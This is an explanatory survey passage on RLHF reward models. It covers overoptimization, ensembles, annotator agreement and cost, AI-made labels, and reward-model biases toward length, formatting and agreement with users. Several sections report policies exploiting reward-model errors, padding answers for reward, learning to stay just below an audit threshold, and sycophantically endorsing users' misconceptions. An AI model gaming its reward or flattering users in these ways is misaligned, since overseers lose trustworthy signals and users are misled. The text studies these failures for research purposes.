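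Shapira and colleagues instead propose a targeted penalty, which subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep sycophancy at its original level. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 points, the size of the gap. They prove that, of all policies that don't increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF produces. The researchers haven't tested the correction in training. It requires trainers to know about the bias and have a reliable detector for it, since a faulty detector gives the policy another score to exploit.

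An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which reduces the errors they don't share. In the best-of-16 example, averaging five models with independent errors raises the winner's true value from 1.25 to 1.61, close to the maximum of 1.77. If half of the error variance is common to all the models, the value is 1.40 with five models and can't exceed 1.44 however many models are added. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

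A large enough error in just one model can also make averaging fail. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore tests two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. Both are forms of pessimism that use disagreement to measure uncertainty. Neither protects against an error that all the models share.

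Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to study how much of their error reward models share. For each task and model size, they did five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each resulting model five times, which gave 25 reward models. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave different answers the top score more than half the time, and reinforcement learning widened such disagreements. Ensembles did better than single models, and those that combined different pretraining runs did best. Even with these ensembles, the policies still exploited errors that the reward models shared. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced ones that were too long, and training for helpfulness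 produced formulaic answers.

Fresh comparisons address a different weakness, the reward model's lack of training on the kind of answer the policy now writes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. It doesn't change the loss that $a$ reflects.

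Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds, but a small amount of overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of that advantage came from having more data, but using only the latest comparisons also beat a single round, so newer comparisons helped regardless of the amount of data. Restarting from the SFT model each round was safest, because policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

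A less demanding way to add information is to check only some of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score of randomly chosen answers with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was a large overestimate. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. When they instead checked only answers with suspicious proxy scores, they found an early sign that policies learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers a check.

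Checks and new comparisons correct the reward model's errors in predicting labels, but not a bias in the labels themselves. In the flattery example, a second round of comparisons from the same people would produce the same reward gap of 0.5. If the policy restarts from the SFT model, flattery ends at 65% again. If it continues from the first round's policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy, the odds of flattery grow by another factor of 7.4 and flattery reaches 93%.

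## Studies of annotators: agreement, time and price

When two people compare the same two answers, they pick the same one about three times in four, whereas random choices would agree half the time. Reward models learn from labels of about this quality, so agreement rates are a natural starting point for estimating the error in the comparisons.

### Agreement and the error behind it

Agreement rates depend on who makes the comparisons and what they compare. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers to the varied requests that OpenAI's customers send. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on summaries of Reddit posts. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that searches the web before answering a question, and its labelers compared long answers that included references. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,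 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared labels from Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 pairs of chat answers. The most recent figures come from *Human or Synthetic?* by Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in which two of the authors each judged the same 50 pairs of chat answers and 50 pairs of summaries.

Agreement isn't accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that each person picks the worse one with probability $e$, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ and the error rate $e$ satisfy

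$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

| Who compared what | Agreement | Implied error per label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues: labelers who made the training data, mixed requests | 72.6% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: separate labelers, mixed requests | 77.3% | 13% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labelers, summaries | 72% | 17% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers, summaries | 73% | 16% |
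| *WebGPT*: labelers, long answers with references | 73% | 16% |
| Bai and colleagues: a researcher and a crowdworker, chat answers | 63% | 24.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues: two authors, chat answers | 80% | 11% |
| Banerjee and colleagues: two authors, summaries | 60% | 28% |

The percentages in the last two rows are rough estimates. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points for the 80% figure and ±14 for the 60% figure, so the 60% figure is consistent with guessing.

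The 24.5% error rate derived from the 63% agreement assumes that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers make mistakes equally often. If the researchers erred 16% of the time, as the model implies for Stiennon and colleagues' researchers, the crowdworkers erred 31% of the time. Low agreement isn't surprising here, because Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their writing, not for how well their labels matched anyone else's. They also suspect that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

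Careful selection of labelers doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Ouyang and colleagues screened the labelers who made their training data, partly for agreement with the researchers. A separate group that took no screening test agreed with one another more often than the screened labelers did.

In an older study, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25% agreement. A labeler and an author agreed 38% of the time on summaries and 44% on the sentiment of a text. These rates are far lower than the ones above, but they aren't comparable with rates for pairs.

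### What more votes buy

Trainers can reduce random mistakes by asking three people and taking the majority answer. If each person errs independently with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability $3e^2-2e^3$. Three votes therefore cut an error rate of 16% to about 7%, and one of 24.5% to about 15%, at three times the price.

Stiennon and colleagues had enough pairs with several labels to test this. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, close to the 78% the model predicts. The rise is modest because the researchers make mistakes too, which would limit agreement to about 83% however many labelers voted.

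That result also counts against another explanation for 72% agreement, that everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. Extra votes would not help in that case, because the majority of three random votes is still random. Since three votes did help, many of the disagreements must have been on pairs where most people lean the same way. Real datasets probably also contain some pairs where people choose at random.

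Even so, most projects buy one label per pair. Ouyang and colleagues did so "for cost reasons", and Stiennon and colleagues did so to get as many labels as possible. Simple arithmetic supports this choice if new pairs are easy to find. The number of labels needed to average out random mistakes is roughly proportional to $1/(1-2e)^2$, so a label with error rate $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one. If two annotators agree 73% of the time, one label is worth 0.46 and the majority of three labels on the same pair is worth 0.74. Three labels on three different pairs are worth 1.38 in total, nearly twice as much for the same money.

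When Stiennon and colleagues tried to clean their data, they found that labels the labelers felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model worse. Removing the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

All of this assumes that one answer is better for everyone. Suppose instead that nobody errs, but on each pair 84% of people truly prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random then agree 73% of the time, as before. With no errors to correct, a majority vote of three only makes the minority's preferred answer win less often, 7% of the time instead of 16%.

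Some disagreement between annotators has causes other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces most of the disagreements it examined to requests that left the task open and to differences in taste over style. The other sources included mistakes and disagreement over whether the model should have refused. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for inattention, unclear guidelines and slips, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as information worth keeping. The two can be hard to distinguish. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that an ambiguous text may divide annotators according to the groups they belong to.

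Asking the same person twice would help tell the two populations apart, because people repeat their own choice every time in the population where nobody errs, but only 73% of the time in the one with independent mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this kind of test to identify "non-attitudes", which are choices by people who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. It recommends dropping these labels or giving them less weight. It also describes preferences that people form on the spot from whatever stands out, which are weak evidence because they change with the context.

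Annotators' stated preferences can also depend on how they are asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings, for both human and AI annotators.

Discussion removes much of the disagreement, at least among colleagues. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their differences came from oversights or different readings of the instructions, though some researchers may have deferred to others. Researchers at one company probably also share more values than members of the public do.

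Trainers often filter out the contested pairs instead. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference, and Meta discarded pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This removes labels that are close to random, but it may also remove the pairs on which people's values differ. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting for agreement can leave comparisons that teach only superficial differences.

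Individual annotators' tastes also have more influence when a few people supply most of the labels. WebGPT had 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half of the data. In the early part of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. If one person who likes bullet points supplies a tenth of the labels, that preference becomes a bias in the dataset.

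### Mistakes that annotators share

Agreement between annotators can't reveal an error that they all make. The equation for $a$ has a second solution, in which 73% agreement means that each label is wrong 84% of the time. This is implausible for whole datasets, but it can hold for particular kinds of pairs. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) makes the same point about well-known biases in human reasoning, which may lead every annotator to agree on the wrong answer. Finding such errors requires checking the labels against better evidence.

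Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied how well crowdworkers detect factual errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive each text was. To estimate the truth, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

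The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The clearest evidence comes from the cautious answers, which the crowdworkers thought contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone. By the authors' count, the cautious answers contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Inattention doesn't explain this. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and annotators gave these the lower rating over 97% of the time. But annotators also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their poor overall impression of these answers seems to have affected how they judged accuracy.

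Factual errors also had little effect on the quality ratings, even when annotators noticed them. In Hosking and colleagues' regression of overall quality on ten types of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and contradictions of the source text had much smaller effects. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence. The study used ratings and error marks, not forced choices, so the effect in pairwise comparisons could be larger or smaller.

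Bai and colleagues saw something similar in real comparisons. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links, probably without clicking on them, although a broken link is about the easiest falsehood to check.

Instructions can also lead annotators to favor hedged answers. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges on simple questions. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Annotators' attitude to confidence therefore varies with their instructions, so trainers can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere.

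Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes several other known biases. People favour longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them, and they give too much weight to an answer's opening. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery, which comes from the annotators themselves and which labelling instructions rarely mention. He reports the idea of having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that nobody judges an answer to their own opinion. That would make long conversations hard to collect, because the person judging each reply normally writes the next message.

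### Errors in demonstrations

Demonstrations have no simple equivalent of an agreement rate. Two people asked to write a letter of condolence may both write good ones without sharing a sentence, so a difference between them doesn't mean that either made a mistake. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from people who compared demonstrations with a model's answers.

In these tests, human answers did slightly worse than model answers. Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of its own demonstrators 56% of the time. Crowdworkers preferred Bai and colleagues' model about 57% of the time to professional writers hired to write helpful and honest answers. Demonstrations are therefore far from perfect, but the judges in the second test came from the same workforce that liked dead links, so the 57% may partly reflect faults in the judging rather than the writing. Bai and colleagues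 also advise caution about the result.

Demonstrations can also be biased in style. Banerjee and colleagues found that human summaries of Reddit posts often leave off the final full stop, and that models learn to do the same from SFT. They also trained models on comments from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which a Reddit comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier one. SFT on the preferred comments probably made the models sound more like forum posters. Such habits may be harmless, unlike factual errors.

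AI now writes many demonstrations. For Llama 3, Meta sampled new SFT data from its latest models in each of six rounds of training. If one model writes all the answers, its errors recur throughout the data. Contractors who paste in a chatbot's answers without disclosing it have the same effect, and the developer still pays them for human work.

Meta also used a format between a demonstration and a comparison. After ranking the answers, its annotators could edit the best one to improve it, which gave some prompts three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected. Editing helps when every answer is poor. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs in the model's safety data.

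### Time and price

Judging answers is usually quicker than writing them, but careful judging still takes time. In WebGPT, a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. In the full comparison procedure, contractors read both answers and their references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then chose between the answers. They could skip most of these steps 90% of the time, and training used only the final choice.

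For WebGPT, a comparison cost less than a demonstration, but the comparisons cost more in total. OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 1,550 hours, and 21,548 comparisons, which took about 3,590 hours. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, a demonstration would cost $5 and a comparison $3.33, for totals of about $31,000 and $72,000.

Published annotation prices are scarce. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, collected two prices for human annotation and calculated their own for AI annotation. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the price of a human comparison from an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 attempts to provoke harmful answers.

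| Item | Price | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | Examples written for a benchmark project in 2021 |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | A commercial annotation service |
| Human comparison | $1.30–$1.55 | Banerjee and colleagues' estimate |
| AI demonstration | $0.0023 | GPT-4o, February 2025 |
| AI label for one comparison | $0.0011 | GPT-4o, February 2025 |
| AI-made comparison, including the conversation, both answers and 32 votes | $0.010–$0.019 | Open models, 2026 |

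It isn't clear from these figures that a human comparison is cheaper. The human prices also can't apply to work like WebGPT's, because $0.67 for ten minutes is a wage of about $4 an hour. That price must be for much quicker judgements. Expert demonstrations in medicine or programming would presumably cost far more than the short examples in the first row.

The total cost of preference data depends more on the number of labels than on the price of each. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts with rankings and about 13,000 with demonstrations. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, so the rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. HH-RLHF, the dataset from Bai and colleagues, has about 160,000 comparisons. Meta collected 1,418,091 for Llama 2, which would cost between $950,000 and $1.8 million at $0.67 to $1.30 each. Meta may well have paid more, because its conversations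 were about three times as long as those in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Recent open projects are much smaller. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data, and Banerjee and colleagues list about 18,000 samples for their copy of HelpSteer3. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. New teams often use AI feedback instead.

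The price per label also leaves out substantial costs. Ziegler and colleagues had to pay for quality-control questions and for labels they later discarded because the workers had done poorly. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, costs about $500,000, and he expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model.

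### Why comparisons go out of date

A reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and *Llama 2* reports that the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without them. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week in the last phase of their project and collected 22,000 comparisons over five weeks.

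Demonstrations stay useful when the policy changes. A person's good answer to a question about tax is still a good answer, and SFT normally starts from the pretrained model anyway. Lambert notes that buying demonstrations is less time-sensitive for the same reason.

Comparisons can cost more than demonstrations in total, even when each one costs less, because they may be collected over several rounds. Collecting 10,000 demonstrations once at $1 each costs $10,000. Collecting 10,000 comparisons at $0.67 each costs $6,700 per round, or about $40,000 over six rounds. Old comparisons keep some of their value. For Llama 3, Meta trained each new reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO.

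Later comparisons may also be less informative, because as a policy improves and becomes more consistent, its answers to a prompt grow more alike and people find it harder to choose between them. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from the SFT model and the other from a person, but only about 65% when both came from the same RLHF policy. In the simple model, the error per label rises from 11% to 23%, and averaging it out takes twice as many labels. The two agreement rates come from different kinds of pairs, so they are only a rough guide to what happens over a single project.

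### AI-made labels

AI annotators remove most of the cost of judging the same pair repeatedly. Banerjee and colleagues used an open model with 8 billion parameters to write conversations, each ending in two candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model to judge them. The judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the order of the answers shuffled. About 105,000 comparisons for helpfulness cost $1,068, or about one cent each, compared with their estimate of $1.30 for a human comparison. Writing the conversations accounted for only $16 of the total. Judging cost far more because the judge produced hundreds of tokens for each vote.

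Extra votes from one model remove the randomness in its choices but not its biases. A single vote matched the judge's own majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries, which shows only that the judge was consistent. *TaP* (2025) reports over 90% agreement among different AI annotators on 300 pairs, compared with nearly 80% among people. Agreement between a person and an AI annotator ranged from close to 80% to 90%.

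*TaP* concludes that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. They do seem to predict a person's choice about as well as another person would, which is encouraging with respect to noise. But a model that had learned people's bias toward confident answers would also predict their choices well, so this result doesn't rule out bias. The high agreement among AI annotators may also come partly from shared mistakes.

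AI labelling still involves people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI annotators received nearly the same guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. If the guideline doesn't include checking whether links work, neither the people nor the models are likely to check.

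## Tests of trained reward models: accuracy and systematic bias

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, because random errors in the labels partly cancel out during training. It can also be less accurate if it relies on a feature, such as length, that is only weakly correlated with quality. Researchers test reward models on comparisons kept out of the training data, on pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and on pairs that differ in a single feature.

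### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the fifth group, so most of what they learned also applied to new labelers.

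No reward model could have scored 100% on this test, because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, and the reward model scores the truly better answer higher with probability $q$. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy $m$ is

$$m = q(1-e)+(1-q)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

The agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers implies that $e$ is about 16%. A perfect reward model would then score 84%, and a measured accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83%. Noise also shrinks the measured differences between reward models, so a model whose true accuracy is ten points higher than another's would score less than seven points higher.

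The correction fails if the reward model and the labels share a bias, because the shared errors then count as correct predictions. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that always picking the longer answer predicts 55.7% of the human choices in WebGPT's comparisons, while the paper's trained reward model predicts 61.5%. High accuracy on such a test may partly reflect how well a model has learned the annotators' habits.

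### What the 26% in the SEAL audit measures

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on HH-RLHF, which was part of the model's training data. In 26% of the 160,800 pairs, the model scored the rejected answer above the one people chose. The abstract links this figure to pairs where a language model disagreed with the human labels, but the results give it for the whole dataset. An earlier version of the reward model, which hadn't trained on HH-RLHF, ranked 43% of the pairs against the human choice. Training helped overall, although it reversed the order in 8% of pairs that the earlier version had ranked as people did.

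The 26% is a rate of disagreement with human labels, not an error rate. Bai and colleagues' agreement figures imply that roughly a quarter of such labels are wrong, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with about that many. Revel and colleagues found some evidence that label noise explains part of the figure. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness, and it rated the two answers equally in 73% of the pairs. When its ratings differed, they matched the human label 86% of the time if both versions of the reward model had agreed with that label, but only 34% of the time if neither had. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove the human label wrong.

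The audit also estimated how different features of an answer affected the reward model's score. Other features being equal, harmless answers scored 0.85 points below harmful ones before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points above them afterwards. The advantage of eloquent answers fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so training on people's choices reduced this stylistic bias but did not remove it. When the researchers used a language model to change the style but not the meaning of 1% of the pairs, agreement with the human labels dropped from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the text sounded accounted for the drop.

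### Pairs with a known better answer

Benchmarks avoid much of the label noise by using answers that someone can check. *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts with one better and one worse answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. It normally sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

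The table compares the best model in their results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

| Domain | How the authors established the right answer | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | Two language models agreed on which answers were accurate | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked a rule such as "avoid the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
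| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | Questions with several right answers, written by hand | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The reward model did worst on precise instructions and mathematics, where trainers can often replace it with a program that checks the answer. The Ties domain tests how far apart the scores are as well as their order. When the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both far above a wrong answer.

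Both models date from 2025, and newer general-purpose models would probably do better as judges. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on it without the Ties domain. Predicting what suits a particular person is now a harder problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, although near-perfect accuracy was possible with the right information about the user. Larger models weren't reliably better, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same series in all three domains.

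### Length

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets: human choices between WebGPT's answers, upvotes on the Stack Exchange question sites, and the AI-made RLCD set, in which a language model was told to be helpful when writing one answer and not to be when writing the other. They measured how closely scores tracked length among eight answers to the same prompt. To test whether the labels caused any link between score and length, they also trained on balanced data, dropping pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by the same margins.

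| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The labels favour longer answers only mildly, but the scores correlate strongly with length, so training seems to have amplified the bias. The correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT means that length accounts for about half of the variance in scores. The reward models could barely distinguish between the answers in most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer. Length is easy to learn, so a small model relies on it when it can't detect much else. Balancing the WebGPT labels by length removed nearly all of the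 model's accuracy. On RLCD, the correlation remained after balancing, so the imbalance in the labels can't be its only cause.

Policies trained against the reward models also gained reward by writing longer answers. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from higher scores at a given length, and the rest came from longer answers. The figure was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack Exchange. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's in 56%, 59% and 64% of cases on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned reward models.

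Those annotators were language models, which may themselves favor longer answers. But the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and repetition, so the model had to write more descriptively to reach the target.

A later method, ODIN (2024), trains two scores together, one that tracks response length and one that correlates with length as little as possible. Trainers discard the length score before reinforcement learning, which may also remove credit for detail that readers want.

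### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Long answers often have more headings and lists, so a test of formatting has to control for content. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models detect small changes in content and are robust to style. It pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and presents each as short text, long plain text, or long text with Markdown formatting. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, leading reward models picked the right one only 46.6% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

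*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models on one feature at a time by rewriting answers. To test vagueness, for example, a language model rewrites an answer to touch on many topics without detail, then rewrites it again to be specific at about the same length. Comparing two rewritten versions avoids mistaking the effect of rewriting for the effect of vagueness. Across length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the reward models scored the version with more of the feature higher in over 60% of pairs, and their rankings conflicted with people's preferences about 40% of the time.

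The labels don't seem to explain this, because the features had a slightly negative average correlation with human choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the scores of a strong reward model (0.36). People may still favour formatting in other settings, as Lambert reports.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on questions where the user states a misconception. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore reflects both sycophancy and a preference for helpful answers, since a bare correction is also less helpful.

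Some of this bias was in the labels. The same researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Fitting the reward model can also add an error that the labels don't contain. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, for example, the proxy models failed to learn the gold models' penalty on sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that the bias also varies between questions.

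### Values inherited from the pretrained model

A reward model starts as a language model, and some of what it rewards comes from that model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same comparisons to train reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

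*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 54 prompts and to word lists that psychologists use to study values. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Before any preference training, the pretrained models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

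To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. Training on more data reduced the gap, which was small with about 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, a gap remained between models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and those built on Llama or Gemma.

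One-word answers are a limited measure of values, and nobody has shown how much these gaps change a policy's ordinary answers. An SFT policy also inherits values from its pretrained model, so this bias isn't unique to RLHF. But in RLHF, pretraining influences the policy both through its starting point and through the reward, and the reward model may carry over values from a different company's model. Reward models inherit abilities as well as values. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than ones built on Llama models ten times the size.

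### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Best-of-$n$ depends on accuracy, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, and the models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. In reinforcement learning, however, higher scores helped only up to a point. Among 17 reward models, those with poor scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from about 50% to 69% produced policies that were all about equally good. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different language model than the policy was. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the original RewardBench score and training results among the top models.

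Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores above the policy's average. If a reward model gives a policy's three likely answers scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, its accuracy is perfect but it provides almost no push. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*,

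$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

which is large when the reward model separates the answers that the policy actually tends to write. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of the order of $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaging the variance over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy too, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

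They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained some reward models on the policy's own answers and others on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
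| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them made to fail, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general. The theorem is also about how fast the true reward rises. With longer training, the true reward under the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

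Errors also differ in how much they matter, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the paper's simplified setting, the push on each answer is its probability times its lead over the average, or 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training therefore first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would prevent this, whereas one that wrongly scored a common bad answer as mediocre would cause training to stall on that answer.

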